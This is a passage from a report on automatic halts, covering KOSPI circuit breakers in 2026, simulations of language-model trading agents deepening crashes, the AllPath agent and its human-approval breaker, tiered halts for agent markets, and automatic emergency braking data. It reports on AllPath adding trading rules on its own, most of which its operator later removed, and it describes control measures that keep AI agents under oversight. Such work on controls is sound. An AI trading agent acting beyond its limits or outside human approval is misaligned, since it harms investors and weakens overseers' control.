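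On other days, the index recovered part of its loss. On 9 March it was 8.1% down when trading stopped and almost unchanged just after trading resumed, according to bne IntelliNews' *South Korean stocks nosedive over 8%* (2026). Financial News' *KOSPI holds the 5,200 level despite circuit breaker...KOSDAQ closes at 1,100* (2026) reported that it closed 5.96% down. On 7 July it recovered to close 4.9% down, but lost another 5.4% the next day.

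KOSPI rose the day after nine of the 12 halts before 13 July, including a 9.6% gain after the record fall in March, but this pattern weakened in July. Financial News links the change to margin calls, in which brokers require investors who bought with borrowed money to put up more cash or sell. A 20-minute halt gives these investors a little time to find money, but it doesn't reduce what they owe.

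On 6 November, trading stopped three minutes after the open, including the one-minute confirmation period. The index must therefore have been down more than 8% almost from the start, because of overnight news. A sidecar on program selling followed soon after trading resumed, but prices weren't necessarily falling again, since the sidecar's trigger is also measured from the previous day's close.

Sidecars did not prevent halts on other days. On 29 July the exchange used one to suspend program selling at 10:55 a.m., but had to halt the whole market about an hour and a half later. By then it had used sidecars 43 times that year on KOSPI and 27 times on KOSDAQ, according to Money Today's *Sidecar (futures market circuit breaker) and circuit breaker triggered 83 times* (2026). The exchange kept using sidecars after the tenth halt. On 23 November, The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side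 sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reported one for the second trading day in a row, with KOSPI at 4,211. That was 54% below its high of about 9,170 on 23 June.

#### Why the same threshold triggered so often

Part of the explanation is that the market became more volatile while the threshold stayed at 8%. The table uses Money Today's figures for average daily volatility:

| Period | Average daily volatility | 8% threshold as a multiple of it |
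|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1% | 8 |
| January to July 2026 | 2.88% | 2.8 |
| June 2026 | 3.57% | 2.2 |
| July 2026 | 4.43% | 1.8 |

In 2025, an 8% fall was extraordinary, but by July 2026 it was less than twice an average day's movement. Chen advises regulators to set thresholds in proportion to a market's normal volatility, because a tight threshold in a volatile market will trigger the magnet effect too often. But regulators could not apply this mechanically. A threshold that stayed at eight times average volatility would have risen to 35% in July, well above the 20% fall that closes the Korean market for the day, and would have allowed larger falls just when investors were most frightened.

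Analysts also blamed leveraged exchange-traded funds, which multiply the daily gain or loss on a share. Leveraged funds tied to Samsung Electronics and SK hynix, two chip makers that dominate the index, began trading at the end of May. Five of the first seven halts came after that.

Leveraged funds, which promise a multiple of a share's daily return, have to sell after the share falls. Suppose a fund with $100 million of investors' money promises twice the daily return, so it holds a $200 million position. If the share falls 10%, the fund loses $20 million. It now has $80 million of investors' money, so its position should be $160 million, but it still holds $180 million. It therefore sells $20 million of shares, which can push the price down further. Other leveraged funds have to sell for the same reason, and a halt only postpones the sales.

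A researcher at Yuanta Securities, quoted by Financial News, thought news about earnings and investment ratings had set off the fall of 13 July, and leveraged funds, derivatives and foreign selling had amplified it. The timing fits, but foreign selling and the war could also explain some of the increase in volatility. Yang Ji-hwan of Daishin Securities suggested stricter requirements for leveraged products and their buyers, which would address the selling more directly than a new threshold would.

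It is still unclear from the Korean cases whether the halts made matters worse. Kim's data end in May 2025, before the funds existed and before most of the halts. Applying the same method to 2026 would cover many more days near the threshold, but researchers would have to separate the pull of the threshold from the effects of forced selling, which also increases as prices fall.

### Halts caused by exchange errors

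Trading halts sometimes stop price swings that exchanges or data processors themselves caused. On 24 January 2023, a manual error involving the NYSE's disaster-recovery system led the exchange to start trading most of its stocks without the usual opening auctions. Orders that should have been matched in an auction traded one after another, and prices swung widely. The limit up-limit down (LULD) mechanism paused trading in more than 80 stocks, including Walmart and McDonald's, and the exchange later cancelled more than 4,000 trades.

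The pauses were correctly triggered, because prices really were disorderly. They gave traders time to notice that the problem was with the exchange, not the companies. They could not undo trades already made, so the exchange also had to cancel some.

On 3 June 2024, a fault in the halt mechanism stopped trading in about 40 securities. A software update had caused the processor that calculates price bands for NYSE-listed stocks to produce wrong bands. Berkshire Hathaway's Class A shares appeared to fall from about $627,000 to $185.10. The exchange halted trading in them for nearly two hours and cancelled the mistaken trades.

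Reopening caused further losses. During the halt, some investors had sent market orders for Berkshire shares, apparently hoping to pay about $185. Because these orders had no price limit, they drove the price to nearly $742,000 when trading resumed, before LULD paused the shares again. The exchange did not cancel those trades. The broker Interactive Brokers took over many of its customers' purchases and lost about $48 million.

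## Simulated markets with language-model traders

It is hard to tell from real markets how much a trading halt helped, because nobody can rerun a crash like that of March 2020 without its halts. In a simulated market, researchers can run the same crash many times, with and without a halt. Wang and Saxena did this with up to 800 simulated investors, each relying on an LLM trading agent.

### Decisions that take four minutes

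The experiment followed from their review of 15 academic designs, none of which described a halt that could act without waiting for the language model. A few designs come close. TradingAgents, the most widely used, has a team of risk-management agents that can overrule a risky trade, but they do this through messages and debate. QuantAgent can raise an alert when prices become unusually volatile, but only after several models have finished running.

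Wang and Saxena timed five full runs of TradingAgents with its smallest supported model and shortest reasoning; other settings would probably be slower. The median decision took more than 240 seconds. Knight's router, at its average rate, built up about $590 million of unwanted positions in 240 seconds.

Published code sometimes includes less protection than its paper describes. QuantAgent's code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss described in its paper, and FinMem's code has a cautious mode that is switched off. None of the seven code releases can send an order to a broker, so anyone who wanted to trade with one would have to add that part and could add limits at the same time. The broker's pre-trade controls would also apply, but they mostly check one order or one customer at a time. They might not prevent a crash like the simulated ones, in which hundreds of customers each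 placed an order of ordinary size.

### How three models responded to news and prices

Wang and Saxena tested small, fast models from three companies: gpt-5.6-luna, deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash. Each model held 300 shares and saw recent prices, its profit or loss so far and, in half the cases, an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for its accounting. It then chose to buy, sell or hold. The 108 test cases combined nine price changes, from −6% to +6% over five minutes, with three stocks, two starting positions, and the presence or absence of the report. Each model answered every case three times.

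DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. The models responded in much the same way to other bad news and to a more elaborate prompt.

Without the report, the models differed. Luna never traded. When its position was already losing money, DeepSeek often sold after a large fall, including 89% of the time after a 6% fall. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall, but could also sell once it had a loss. A model that reacts only to news can start a crash, while one that sells on falling prices can also deepen a crash that something else started.

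The models were also inconsistent at recognising false news. Wang and Saxena showed them four hoaxes that had moved real share prices, and all three models sold every time in response to one of them. On two others, Luna almost always held its shares and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini often identified one famous hoax, but apparently because its training data covered the event, which would not help it recognise a new hoax.

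### The simulated market

The market trades one asset for an hour, in steps of one second. The asset is always worth $100, so any lower price is a mistake that the market should eventually correct. Each second, the price changes as follows:

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

Here λ, the price impact of one share, is $0.0004 in a calm market and rises up to fivefold when prices are volatile, to imitate the shortage of buyers in a crash. "Value traders" buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100 and sell at the same rate when it is above.

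Under steady selling, the price falls until the value traders buy as fast as the seller sells. The fall in dollars is therefore roughly the selling rate, in shares per second, divided by 80. A program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50, or 2.5%. In the simulation, the price fell 2.6%.

Each agent starts with 300 shares and decides once every 240 seconds, the delay measured for TradingAgents. The agents' clocks are staggered, so they don't all decide in the same second. An agent buys or sells with the probabilities measured for its model, and if it sells, it sells everything in one order. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with three shocks:

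- a false headline, which by itself lowers the price by 0.1%
- a sell program of 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers it by 2.6%
- an "outside crash", in which another trader sells 220,000 shares over five minutes and the price falls 9.2%, about as far as in the 2010 flash crash.

They then added four protections. The first, a freeze, blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price falls too far within 60 seconds. The threshold is three standard deviations of a calm market's one-minute movement, only about 0.2% here. The second, loss and position limits, stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position and prevents it from holding more than 300 shares. These controls use prices and positions that a broker can see, so they don't have to wait for the language model. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The fourth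 is the exchange mechanism limit up-limit down (LULD), with a 5% band.

### Results with 400 agents

The table gives the average of the deepest price fall in each run, with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's choices.

| Protection | False headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no protection | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| LULD | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
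| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss and position limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Confirmation by a second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze, limits and confirmation | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The agents nearly doubled the crash caused by an outside seller, from 9.2% to 17.3%, although nobody had deceived or hacked them. They saw a falling price and a loss, and sold. Their investors ended the hour 6.9% worse off than if they had kept their shares. The freeze, or the loss and position limits alone, brought the crash back to 9.2%. None of these controls could reduce it further, because the outside seller was not subject to them.

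The false headline did little harm in a market without agents, but it caused a fall of at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200 and all runs with 300. Four hundred agents hold 120,000 shares, as many as the sell program sells, but they can sell them within four minutes, while the program takes ten. If the agents' sales arrived evenly, the price would fall by about 6%. It fell further, probably because orders of 300 shares sometimes arrive close together.

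The freeze works because the first few sales trigger it, and it then blocks the rest. The loss limit is slower to help after a headline because agents sell before they have lost anything. With that limit alone, 6% of the headline runs still crashed.

LULD did not pause trading in any of the 300 main runs, which covered all three models and populations of 200 and 400 agents. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, so the five-minute average at the centre of the band fell along with the price. In the outside crash, LULD paused trading twice per run and limited the fall to 12.9%.

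### Why halting an agent works better than selling its shares

Wang and Saxena also replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss order at the same 3% threshold. In 400 of 450 runs, the price fell by more than half.

The sales set off the kind of cascade that CME's stop logic is meant to interrupt. If all 400 agents sold in the same second, their 120,000 shares would lower the price by $48 even at the calm-market price impact. The value traders bought far too slowly to offset the sales, since they buy only 240 shares a second when the price is $97. The stop-loss orders bypassed the freeze, so the outside crash still became a collapse in all 150 runs with the freeze switched on.

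A halted agent could leave its investor holding a falling share. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the asset's true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors did 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points worse than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the limits, the price settled within 0.1% of the new value.

That answers the objection only for a single piece of bad news. In the simulation, the asset's value drops once and stays there, so an agent loses nothing by waiting. If a real company's value kept falling for days, a halted agent would keep losing money until a person decided what to do. Investors' interests also conflict, because each would prefer to sell first, even though they all lose if everyone tries to.

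### Why faster agents made crashes worse

A four-minute decision is too slow to protect an investor, so a faster model might seem to be the remedy. In the simulation it made the outside crash much deeper:

| Time between decisions | Most that 400 agents can sell | Depth of the outside crash |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 500 shares a second | 17.3% |
| 120 seconds | 1,000 shares a second | 24.6% |
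| 60 seconds | 2,000 shares a second | 35.9% |

When the price is $90, the value traders buy 800 shares a second. Agents that decide every four minutes sell more slowly than that, but agents that decide every minute can sell more than twice as fast. They also get several chances to react during the five-minute crash, each time at a lower price. With the freeze and the limits in place, the crash stayed at 9.2% even with the fastest agents. Only the halt needs to be fast, and because it is a fixed rule, it is much easier to speed up than a language model.

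### False halts

The freeze also triggers in calm markets, partly because the agents' own trades move the price. The table gives the average number of these false halts per calm hour with 400 agents.

| Trigger | DeepSeek agents | Gemini agents |
|---|---|---|
| Fall of three standard deviations | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Fall of five standard deviations | 0.2 | 1.5 |

If every freeze lasts its full ten minutes, the stricter setting stops Gemini agents from trading for 24 minutes of each calm hour, and the looser one for 15 minutes. DeepSeek agents are frozen for six minutes at the stricter setting and two at the looser one. This would matter little to someone who invests for years, but it would rule out many short-term strategies. The looser setting still worked well when combined with the loss and position limits, keeping every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the depth it reached without agents.

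Real markets would probably produce more false halts at the same setting. The simulated noise follows a normal distribution, in which large moves are very rare, while real share prices jump much more often. News can also cause a sharp fall that has nothing to do with the agents.

### How far the results apply to real markets

The agents' similar timing made a large difference. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, the false headline crashed the market in only 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. This version is more realistic because real customers' agents don't run on a common schedule. But 600 such agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs, and 400 of them still deepened the outside crash to 13.3%. Splitting each sale into four orders similarly prevented headline crashes with 200 agents but not with 400.

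The number of agents needed also depends on the depth of the market. The basic simulation resembles the market for a thinly traded stock. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts in September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same stock and follow the same model.

The simulated value traders steady the price more than real buyers would. They always value the asset correctly, at $100, and buy more as the price falls, whereas many real buyers withdrew in 2010. With 400 agents, halving the number of value traders deepened the outside crash to 31.6%, although the freeze and limits still removed almost all of the agents' effect. The model also has only one asset, so it leaves out the links between funds and shares that caused trouble in August 2015.

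The simulation also favours the halts because its agents don't know that a freeze exists, so they can't produce a magnet effect. An agent that had read its broker's rules might behave differently. The simulation applies each control to every agent, which in practice would require all brokers to adopt it.

The basic finding depends less on how Wang and Saxena represented the models. In a check with 200 agents, they replaced the measured probabilities with a separate call to Luna for each decision after the headline, and the market again crashed in nine of ten runs.

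Other simulations that Wang and Saxena review measured how similarly language models trade, but did not test controls that would stop them. In one, Ross and colleagues found that models that read the same misleading commentary made the same pricing mistakes, and that more capable models behaved more alike. This is different from copying other traders. In laboratory-style tests, language models followed the crowd less than people did and relied more on private information. Wang and Saxena's agents sold together because they saw the same headline or the same price, not because they copied one another.

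### A deployed agent and its breaker

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that has run continuously since August 2026, trading simulated money at live prices. Unlike the 15 academic designs, AllPath enforces limits outside the language model. Ordinary code caps the value of each order and the number of trades per day, and checks each strategy's stop-loss rules. It checks those rules only every 15 to 60 minutes, so detection alone could take up to an hour.

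The agent also reviews its trading every night and proposes changes to its strategies. For the first two and a half weeks, a person had to approve each change. For the next five weeks, changes took effect automatically if they passed code checks. If the account fell by more than a set fraction from its peak, a circuit breaker would let trading continue but again require human approval for changes until a person reset the breaker.

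The breaker never tripped, so its record can't show whether it would work. The code checks did not reject any of the 56 automatic changes either. But the operator later removed 11 of the 19 trading rules that the agent had added on its own, after a median of eight days. The operator may have removed some of them for other reasons, but a breaker triggered by losses could not have caught a questionable rule before it lost money.

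Some of the limits failed because nothing enforced them. All four live strategies were marked as drafts for several days, which left their stop-losses inactive, although every screen showed a normal status. The operator found the problem by checking manually. Knight's $2 million account limit had a similar flaw.

AllPath's stop-losses sell, which is reasonable for one small account whose orders barely move the market. Its value limits never stop an investor from closing an options position, because Zhang considers a control that can trap an investor itself a hazard. Wang and Saxena's results show that the same policy can be dangerous if hundreds of agents trading one stock adopt it.

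### The scale of agent trading in 2026

Trading by AI agents is growing quickly from a small base. The Information reported that Robinhood had more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, when it had 27.7 million customers. The number of agent accounts had more than doubled by September. Professional firms have been more cautious. In the speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden (2026) said that trading firms still mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research.

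In July, Robinhood announced that agents could also trade options, which give the buyer a right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price. Options make loss limits harder to design. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells one option and buys another as protection. The two together can lose at most $400. Without the protective option, the possible loss is $9,900, even though the agent has placed fewer orders and spent less money. A limit on order value would not detect this larger risk, so the control has to calculate the largest possible loss on the whole position.

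### Official warnings

At a European Central Bank conference on 30 June 2026, Breeden of the Bank of England warned that AI agents might amplify volatility if they responded to the same triggers in similar ways. She asked whether markets need guardrails, comparable to circuit breakers or kill switches, that could limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown, but she did not propose a specific rule. Seers of Reuters nevertheless saw a possible change of policy (*Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*), because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were sufficient.

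At the same conference, Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund raised the possibility that fast automated trading could spread to less liquid markets, where circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective (Adrian, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability*). Many of these markets have no central exchange that could halt trading, so protection would depend on controls at each firm.

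A week earlier, seven Democratic members of the US House of Representatives had sent the SEC 13 questions about agent trading. Foster and Sherman (2026) asked whether the SEC had studied herding by agents trained on similar data, and whether it required or recommended safeguards such as position limits, order-size limits and trade approval. The safeguards they listed did not include an automatic halt. They also asked who is liable when an agent supplied by an AI company trades through a broker that does not supervise it.

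In *Project Logos* (2026), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to study language models that act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. BIS plans to compare the models with rule-based traders, find out what makes the models act alike and explore interventions. Breeden suggested that such work could test guardrails, which would be a useful check on Wang and Saxena's results.

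### Tiered halts for markets of AI agents

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed circuit breakers for a broader kind of market, in which AI agents buy services from one another. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, would monitor signs of trouble such as volatility, a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The response would depend on the severity:

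1. The market raises transaction costs or limits the message rate for particular agents or parts of the market.
2. In a more serious case, it pauses all non-essential activity.
3. It resumes full operation only after someone has classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it.

A false alarm should do less harm under a graduated response, because it may cause only a brief slowdown instead of a full stop. But Wang and Saxena's results with split orders suggest that slowing agents down may only raise the number of agents needed for a crash. Tomašev and colleagues do not give thresholds or test the system.

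Tomašev and colleagues also set a stricter rule for resuming, which requires a diagnosis first, whereas the simulated freeze ends after ten minutes whether or not anyone understands what happened. Waiting prevents a faulty agent from starting again, but finding the cause of a software failure can take most of an hour. Agents can also delegate work to other agents, so stopping one may leave its subtasks running. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every delegated task, so that an authorised overseer can stop them all and restart them safely if the halt was a false alarm.

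## Crash data and track tests of automatic braking

Researchers study automatic emergency braking (AEB) by comparing large numbers of cars with and without it, because they can't replay real collisions as they can simulated market crashes. The largest recent comparisons come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which car makers share data with NHTSA. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, analyses the data. According to *PARTS*, NHTSA's overview of the partnership, all members, including the companies whose cars it studies, must agree to every decision.

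### Rear-end crashes

For PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), MITRE linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to police reports from 16 states. The vehicles were from model years 2015 to 2023, and the crashes happened between 2016 and 2023. Vehicles with AEB ran into the back of another vehicle about half as often as those without it:

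| Severity of crash | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval | Model years 2015–2017 | Model years 2021–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% | 45.5% | 51.6% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% | 49.1% | 58.5% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% | 36.1% | 44.3% |

The improvement in newer cars is statistically clear for all crashes combined, but not for the most severe ones, which are much rarer. AEB may do less to prevent severe crashes because they more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers. Every car with AEB in the study also had a collision warning, so the figures measure the combined effect of both systems.

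Police reports don't record how far each car travels in a year. PARTS therefore used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which takes the number of times cars were hit from behind as a measure of how much they were driven. The method assumes that AEB has no effect on being hit from behind. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) tested it on a smaller group of vehicles with known mileage:

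| | With AEB | Without AEB |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 6,104 | 5,213 |
| Were hit from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 |
| First row divided by second | 0.235 | 0.496 |
| Miles driven | 66.8 billion | 23.7 billion |

The ratio is 53% lower for vehicles with AEB. After adjustment for model year, calendar year, state and whether the vehicle belonged to a fleet, the estimated reduction was 48%. A calculation based on miles driven gave a similar figure of 50%.

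Neither method can fully separate the effect of AEB from that of the driver. A cautious driver hits other cars less often but can still be hit from behind, so if cautious people were more likely to buy AEB, the system would look better than it is. The main PARTS study adjusted for the driver's age and gender, alcohol, distraction, weather and speed limit, among other things, but police reports contain little about driving style. Nearly all new cars have AEB, which leaves few without it for comparison. PARTS therefore reduced its estimates for model years from 2020 onwards to avoid crediting AEB with other benefits of a newer car. The study may also have underestimated AEB's effect, because it counted the system as present even if the driver had switched it off.

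The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American organisation funded by insurers, found 43% fewer rear-end crashes among pickups with AEB, according to Fortune (2022). Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that the institute's sister organisation found only 13% fewer property damage claims for cars with AEB. The results are compatible because such claims also cover many kinds of collision that AEB isn't designed to prevent.

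AEB was less effective for older drivers, in bad weather and on full-size pickups. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) looked for these weaknesses in 495,253 rear-end crashes. Cars with AEB should make up a similar share of these crashes in all conditions if the system works equally well everywhere, but their share was higher than average among older drivers, on curves and on wintry roads. Ice is a plausible cause of the wintry-road result, since it lengthens the braking distance however early the system reacts. The result for older drivers could partly reflect which cars they own. PARTS did not treat these shares as measurements of effectiveness.

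### Pedestrian crashes

AEB seems to prevent a much smaller share of pedestrian crashes. PARTS estimated that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles by 8.5% (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%). For serious and fatal crashes, it estimated a 10% reduction, with a wider interval of 1.5% to 17.8%.

IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* (2022) reports a 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes of all severities. The underlying study, *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, compared vehicles with and without automatic braking on models where it was optional. Using the same models makes the cars more alike, but buyers who chose the option may still have differed from those who didn't. PARTS used a different set of cars and included cyclists, but it is unclear whether this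 explains the threefold difference between the two estimates. Chance alone probably doesn't explain it, since 27% is far outside the PARTS interval.

IIHS found no benefit from automatic braking on unlit roads at night. Most American pedestrian deaths happen in the dark, so an average over all conditions can overstate how many deaths the system prevents.

### Track tests at higher speeds

On a test track, engineers can repeat the same crash scenario with different cars and know exactly when each one should brake. IIHS tested AEB at 12 and 25 mph (about 20 and 40 km/h) and dropped the test after 2022, when every car was earning the top rating. The industry's voluntary commitment still uses that test as its standard. According to IIHS, a system can qualify by slowing the car by 10 mph in just one of the two runs. A car that slows from 25 to 15 mph still crashes, but with 64% less kinetic energy.

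The replacement test uses speeds of 31, 37 and 43 mph (50, 60 and 70 km/h). IIHS drives each vehicle towards a dummy car and a dummy motorcycle, and also checks whether it warns the driver about a stationary lorry trailer. In IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025), 22 of 30 vehicles earned one of the top two ratings, "good" or "acceptable", compared with three of the first ten small SUVs tested a year earlier.

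The systems had the most trouble with motorcycles. In the fastest test, every vehicle rated "acceptable" hit the motorcycle, in some cases at more than 25 mph. A car that slows from 43 to 25 mph still has about a third of its original kinetic energy. Every vehicle rated "poor" hit the motorcycle centred in the lane even in the slowest test.

Commercial vehicles did worse in the tests that IIHS (2026) published in October. The results for 11 cargo vans and heavy pickups were:

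| Rating | Test with vehicles ahead | Test with pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 1 | 2 |
| Acceptable | 1 | 3 |
| Marginal | 2 | 4 |
| Poor | 7 | 2 |

Two of the vans had no AEB and rated poor in both tests. Several vehicles avoided an adult dummy at night more reliably than a child dummy in daylight. Their sensors, mounted near the rear-view mirror behind a tall bonnet, sometimes detected the child dummy at a distance but lost it as the vehicle came closer. IIHS thinks the dummy's height may explain this. The problem would especially affect a system that needs continuous confirmation before it brakes.

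Night performance has improved since 2019. For *Nighttime Vehicle Pedestrian Detection Improves, But Risks Remain for Roadside Workers* (2025), AAA, an American motoring organisation, drove four cars from model years 2024 and 2025 at 25 mph toward an adult dummy crossing the road. The cars avoided the dummy 60% of the time at night, compared with 0% in the 2019 test. The 2019 result fits the IIHS crash data, which showed no benefit on dark roads. It is too early to tell how much the improvement has helped real pedestrians, since PARTS found no statistically clear change across model years.

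High-visibility clothing sometimes prevented the cars in AAA's tests from detecting the dummy. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports a similar problem. Human drivers notice reflective strips easily, but a camera system may not recognise the bright pattern as a person.

Cars that pass a standard test can also fail when the test changes slightly. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (November 2026) reported on four new cars with AEB designed for junctions. All four avoided a collision in the standard left-turn tests, but three crashed when another vehicle turned into their path. Manufacturers know the standard tests in advance and can tune their systems to pass them.

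Failure rates on a track don't translate directly into crash rates on the road. Test drivers leave the braking to the car, while real drivers often brake or steer as well. But track conditions are also easier, because the surface is dry and flat and the dummy follows a planned path. A track test can show that a car fails in a particular situation, but finding out how often that situation arises requires crash data.

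### Complaints and recalls over false braking

Crash statistics count the collisions that AEB fails to prevent, but not the times it brakes for nothing. Evidence about these false halts, often called phantom braking, comes mainly from drivers' complaints and from recalls. Four American cases show the range:

| Vehicles | Action | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Mazda 3, model years 2019–2020 | Recall in December 2019, with a software fix | About 35,000 cars |
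| Teslas with a test version of its driver-assistance software | Recall in October 2021, with a software fix | 11,704 cars |
| Tesla Model 3 and Model Y, model years 2021–2022 | NHTSA investigation opened in February 2022 | 354 complaints about 416,000 cars |
| Honda Accord and CR-V, initially model years 2017–2019 | NHTSA investigation opened in February 2022 | 278 complaints about 1.7 million cars |

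By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints about the Teslas. Many described sudden slowing on motorways while the driver-assistance system was controlling the car's speed, so AEB wasn't necessarily responsible. In April 2024 NHTSA began a more detailed stage of the Honda case and extended it to about three million vehicles. Honda had suggested that some owners did not understand the system's limits. That may be true of some complaints, since a driver who is about to steer around an obstacle can mistake correct braking for a fault.

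Complaint counts can't provide a rate of incidents per mile. Suppose the 416,000 Teslas had averaged 5,000 miles each when the investigation opened. The 354 complaints would then be one for every 5.9 million miles. If one incident in 100 led to a complaint, the true rate would be one incident every 59,000 miles, and if one in 1,000 did, it would be one every 5,900. Publicity also encourages people to report incidents they would otherwise have ignored, so a rise in complaints doesn't prove that the cars got worse.

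Connected cars could provide a much better measure, because they can record each activation and the distance driven. PARTS suggests using such pooled data to study how often driver-assistance systems activate. Researchers would still need camera or sensor recordings to determine which activations were false.

### Why an earlier trigger can cause collisions

A lower threshold makes the system brake earlier, which prevents some collisions. But in ordinary driving, situations that only resemble a conflict far outnumber real conflicts, so false halts can increase much faster than prevented crashes.

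The next table illustrates this with assumed figures. In the PARTS mileage data, vehicles without AEB hit the vehicle ahead about 22 times in every 100 million miles, so no trigger can prevent more than about 22 such crashes over that distance. The table assumes that one false halt in 500 leads to the vehicle being hit from behind.

| Trigger | Crashes prevented | False halts | Crashes caused | Net crashes prevented |
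|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 8 | 100 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
| Medium | 11 | 1,000 | 2 | 9 |
| Early | 13 | 10,000 | 20 | −7 |

The medium setting is best here, although it causes ten times as many false halts as the late one. The early setting prevents two more crashes than the medium one but causes 18 more.

How dangerous a false halt is depends strongly on how long it lasts. Suppose that two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 m/s² for no reason and then continues at its new speed. The driver behind brakes at 6 m/s² after a delay. To avoid a collision, the cars must start at least this far apart:

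| Length of false braking | Driver behind reacts in 1.1 s | Driver behind reacts in 2.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 5 m | 10 m |
| 1 s | 10 m | 21 m |
| 2 s | 23 m | 45 m |

False braking rarely causes a crash if the system detects the error within half a second. If detection takes two seconds, a slow-reacting driver following 45 metres (one and a half seconds) behind only just avoids a collision. Designers can therefore reduce the harm from false braking without changing the trigger, by letting the system release the brakes as soon as the evidence of an obstacle disappears. However, the same rule would release the brakes too early if a sensor briefly lost track of a real child.

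The PARTS mileage study indirectly checks the total harm from false halts. If false halts caused many collisions, cars with AEB should be hit from behind more often. They were hit 6% less often per mile, with a confidence interval of 1% to 10%. A second calculation, based on individual vehicles, gave a wider range, from 14% less often to 3% more often.

Even at the least favourable end of that range, the net benefit is large. Cars with AEB were hit from behind about 39 times per 100 million miles, so a 3% increase would mean roughly one extra collision. Over the same distance, AEB prevented about nine collisions with the vehicle ahead. But the study covered only two models from each of nine manufacturers, so it could have missed a badly tuned system on another car. Its data also exclude false halts that frightened people but caused no police-recorded crash.

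False halts should do less harm as more cars have AEB, because the car behind can brake automatically too. IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) supports this. Red light cameras make drivers stop more suddenly, which has led to more rear-end crashes, and IIHS found that AEB helps prevent them. An older car or a motorcycle behind would not have the same protection.

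### Response times of driverless fleets

A driverless taxi's logs can record when it detected a hazard and when it braked, but published safety comparisons mostly report crashes per mile. That rate depends on speed, following distance, route and time of day as well as braking, so a fleet could have fewer crashes because it brakes faster or because it drives more slowly.

Crash rates also depend on what counts as a crash. PARTS cites a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that found 64.9 crashes per million miles, while its own data contain 2.17 crash-involved vehicles per million miles. The first figure came from closely observed city driving and the second from police reports on many kinds of road. A robotaxi fleet could look much better or worse against human drivers depending on which figure is used as the benchmark.

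Simulating the same conflict with different drivers comes closer to isolating collision avoidance. In 2022 Waymo researchers reconstructed a small set of fatal crashes and simulated either Waymo's software or a model of an attentive, sober human driving the car that had to respond to another driver's mistake. The human model avoided 62.5% of the collisions and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Most real drivers would probably do worse than the model because they sometimes look away from the road.

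That result covers steering, braking and any slowing before the conflict, so it doesn't measure response time alone. It is also hard to define when response time starts. A person reacts at a recognisable moment after noticing something unexpected, whereas software updates its predictions many times a second and may slow the car before a hazard is obvious. A meaningful comparison would time both from the same event, such as another car's wheel crossing the lane marking, and report how soon and how hard each braked.

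## Investigations of vehicles that stopped late, wrongly or all at once

Investigators who reconstruct a single incident can often determine how quickly the vehicle reacted, which crash rates can't show. Their reports identify which part of a halt went wrong and how many seconds of delay it caused, but they are little help in estimating how common such a failure is.

### Uber in Tempe, March 2018

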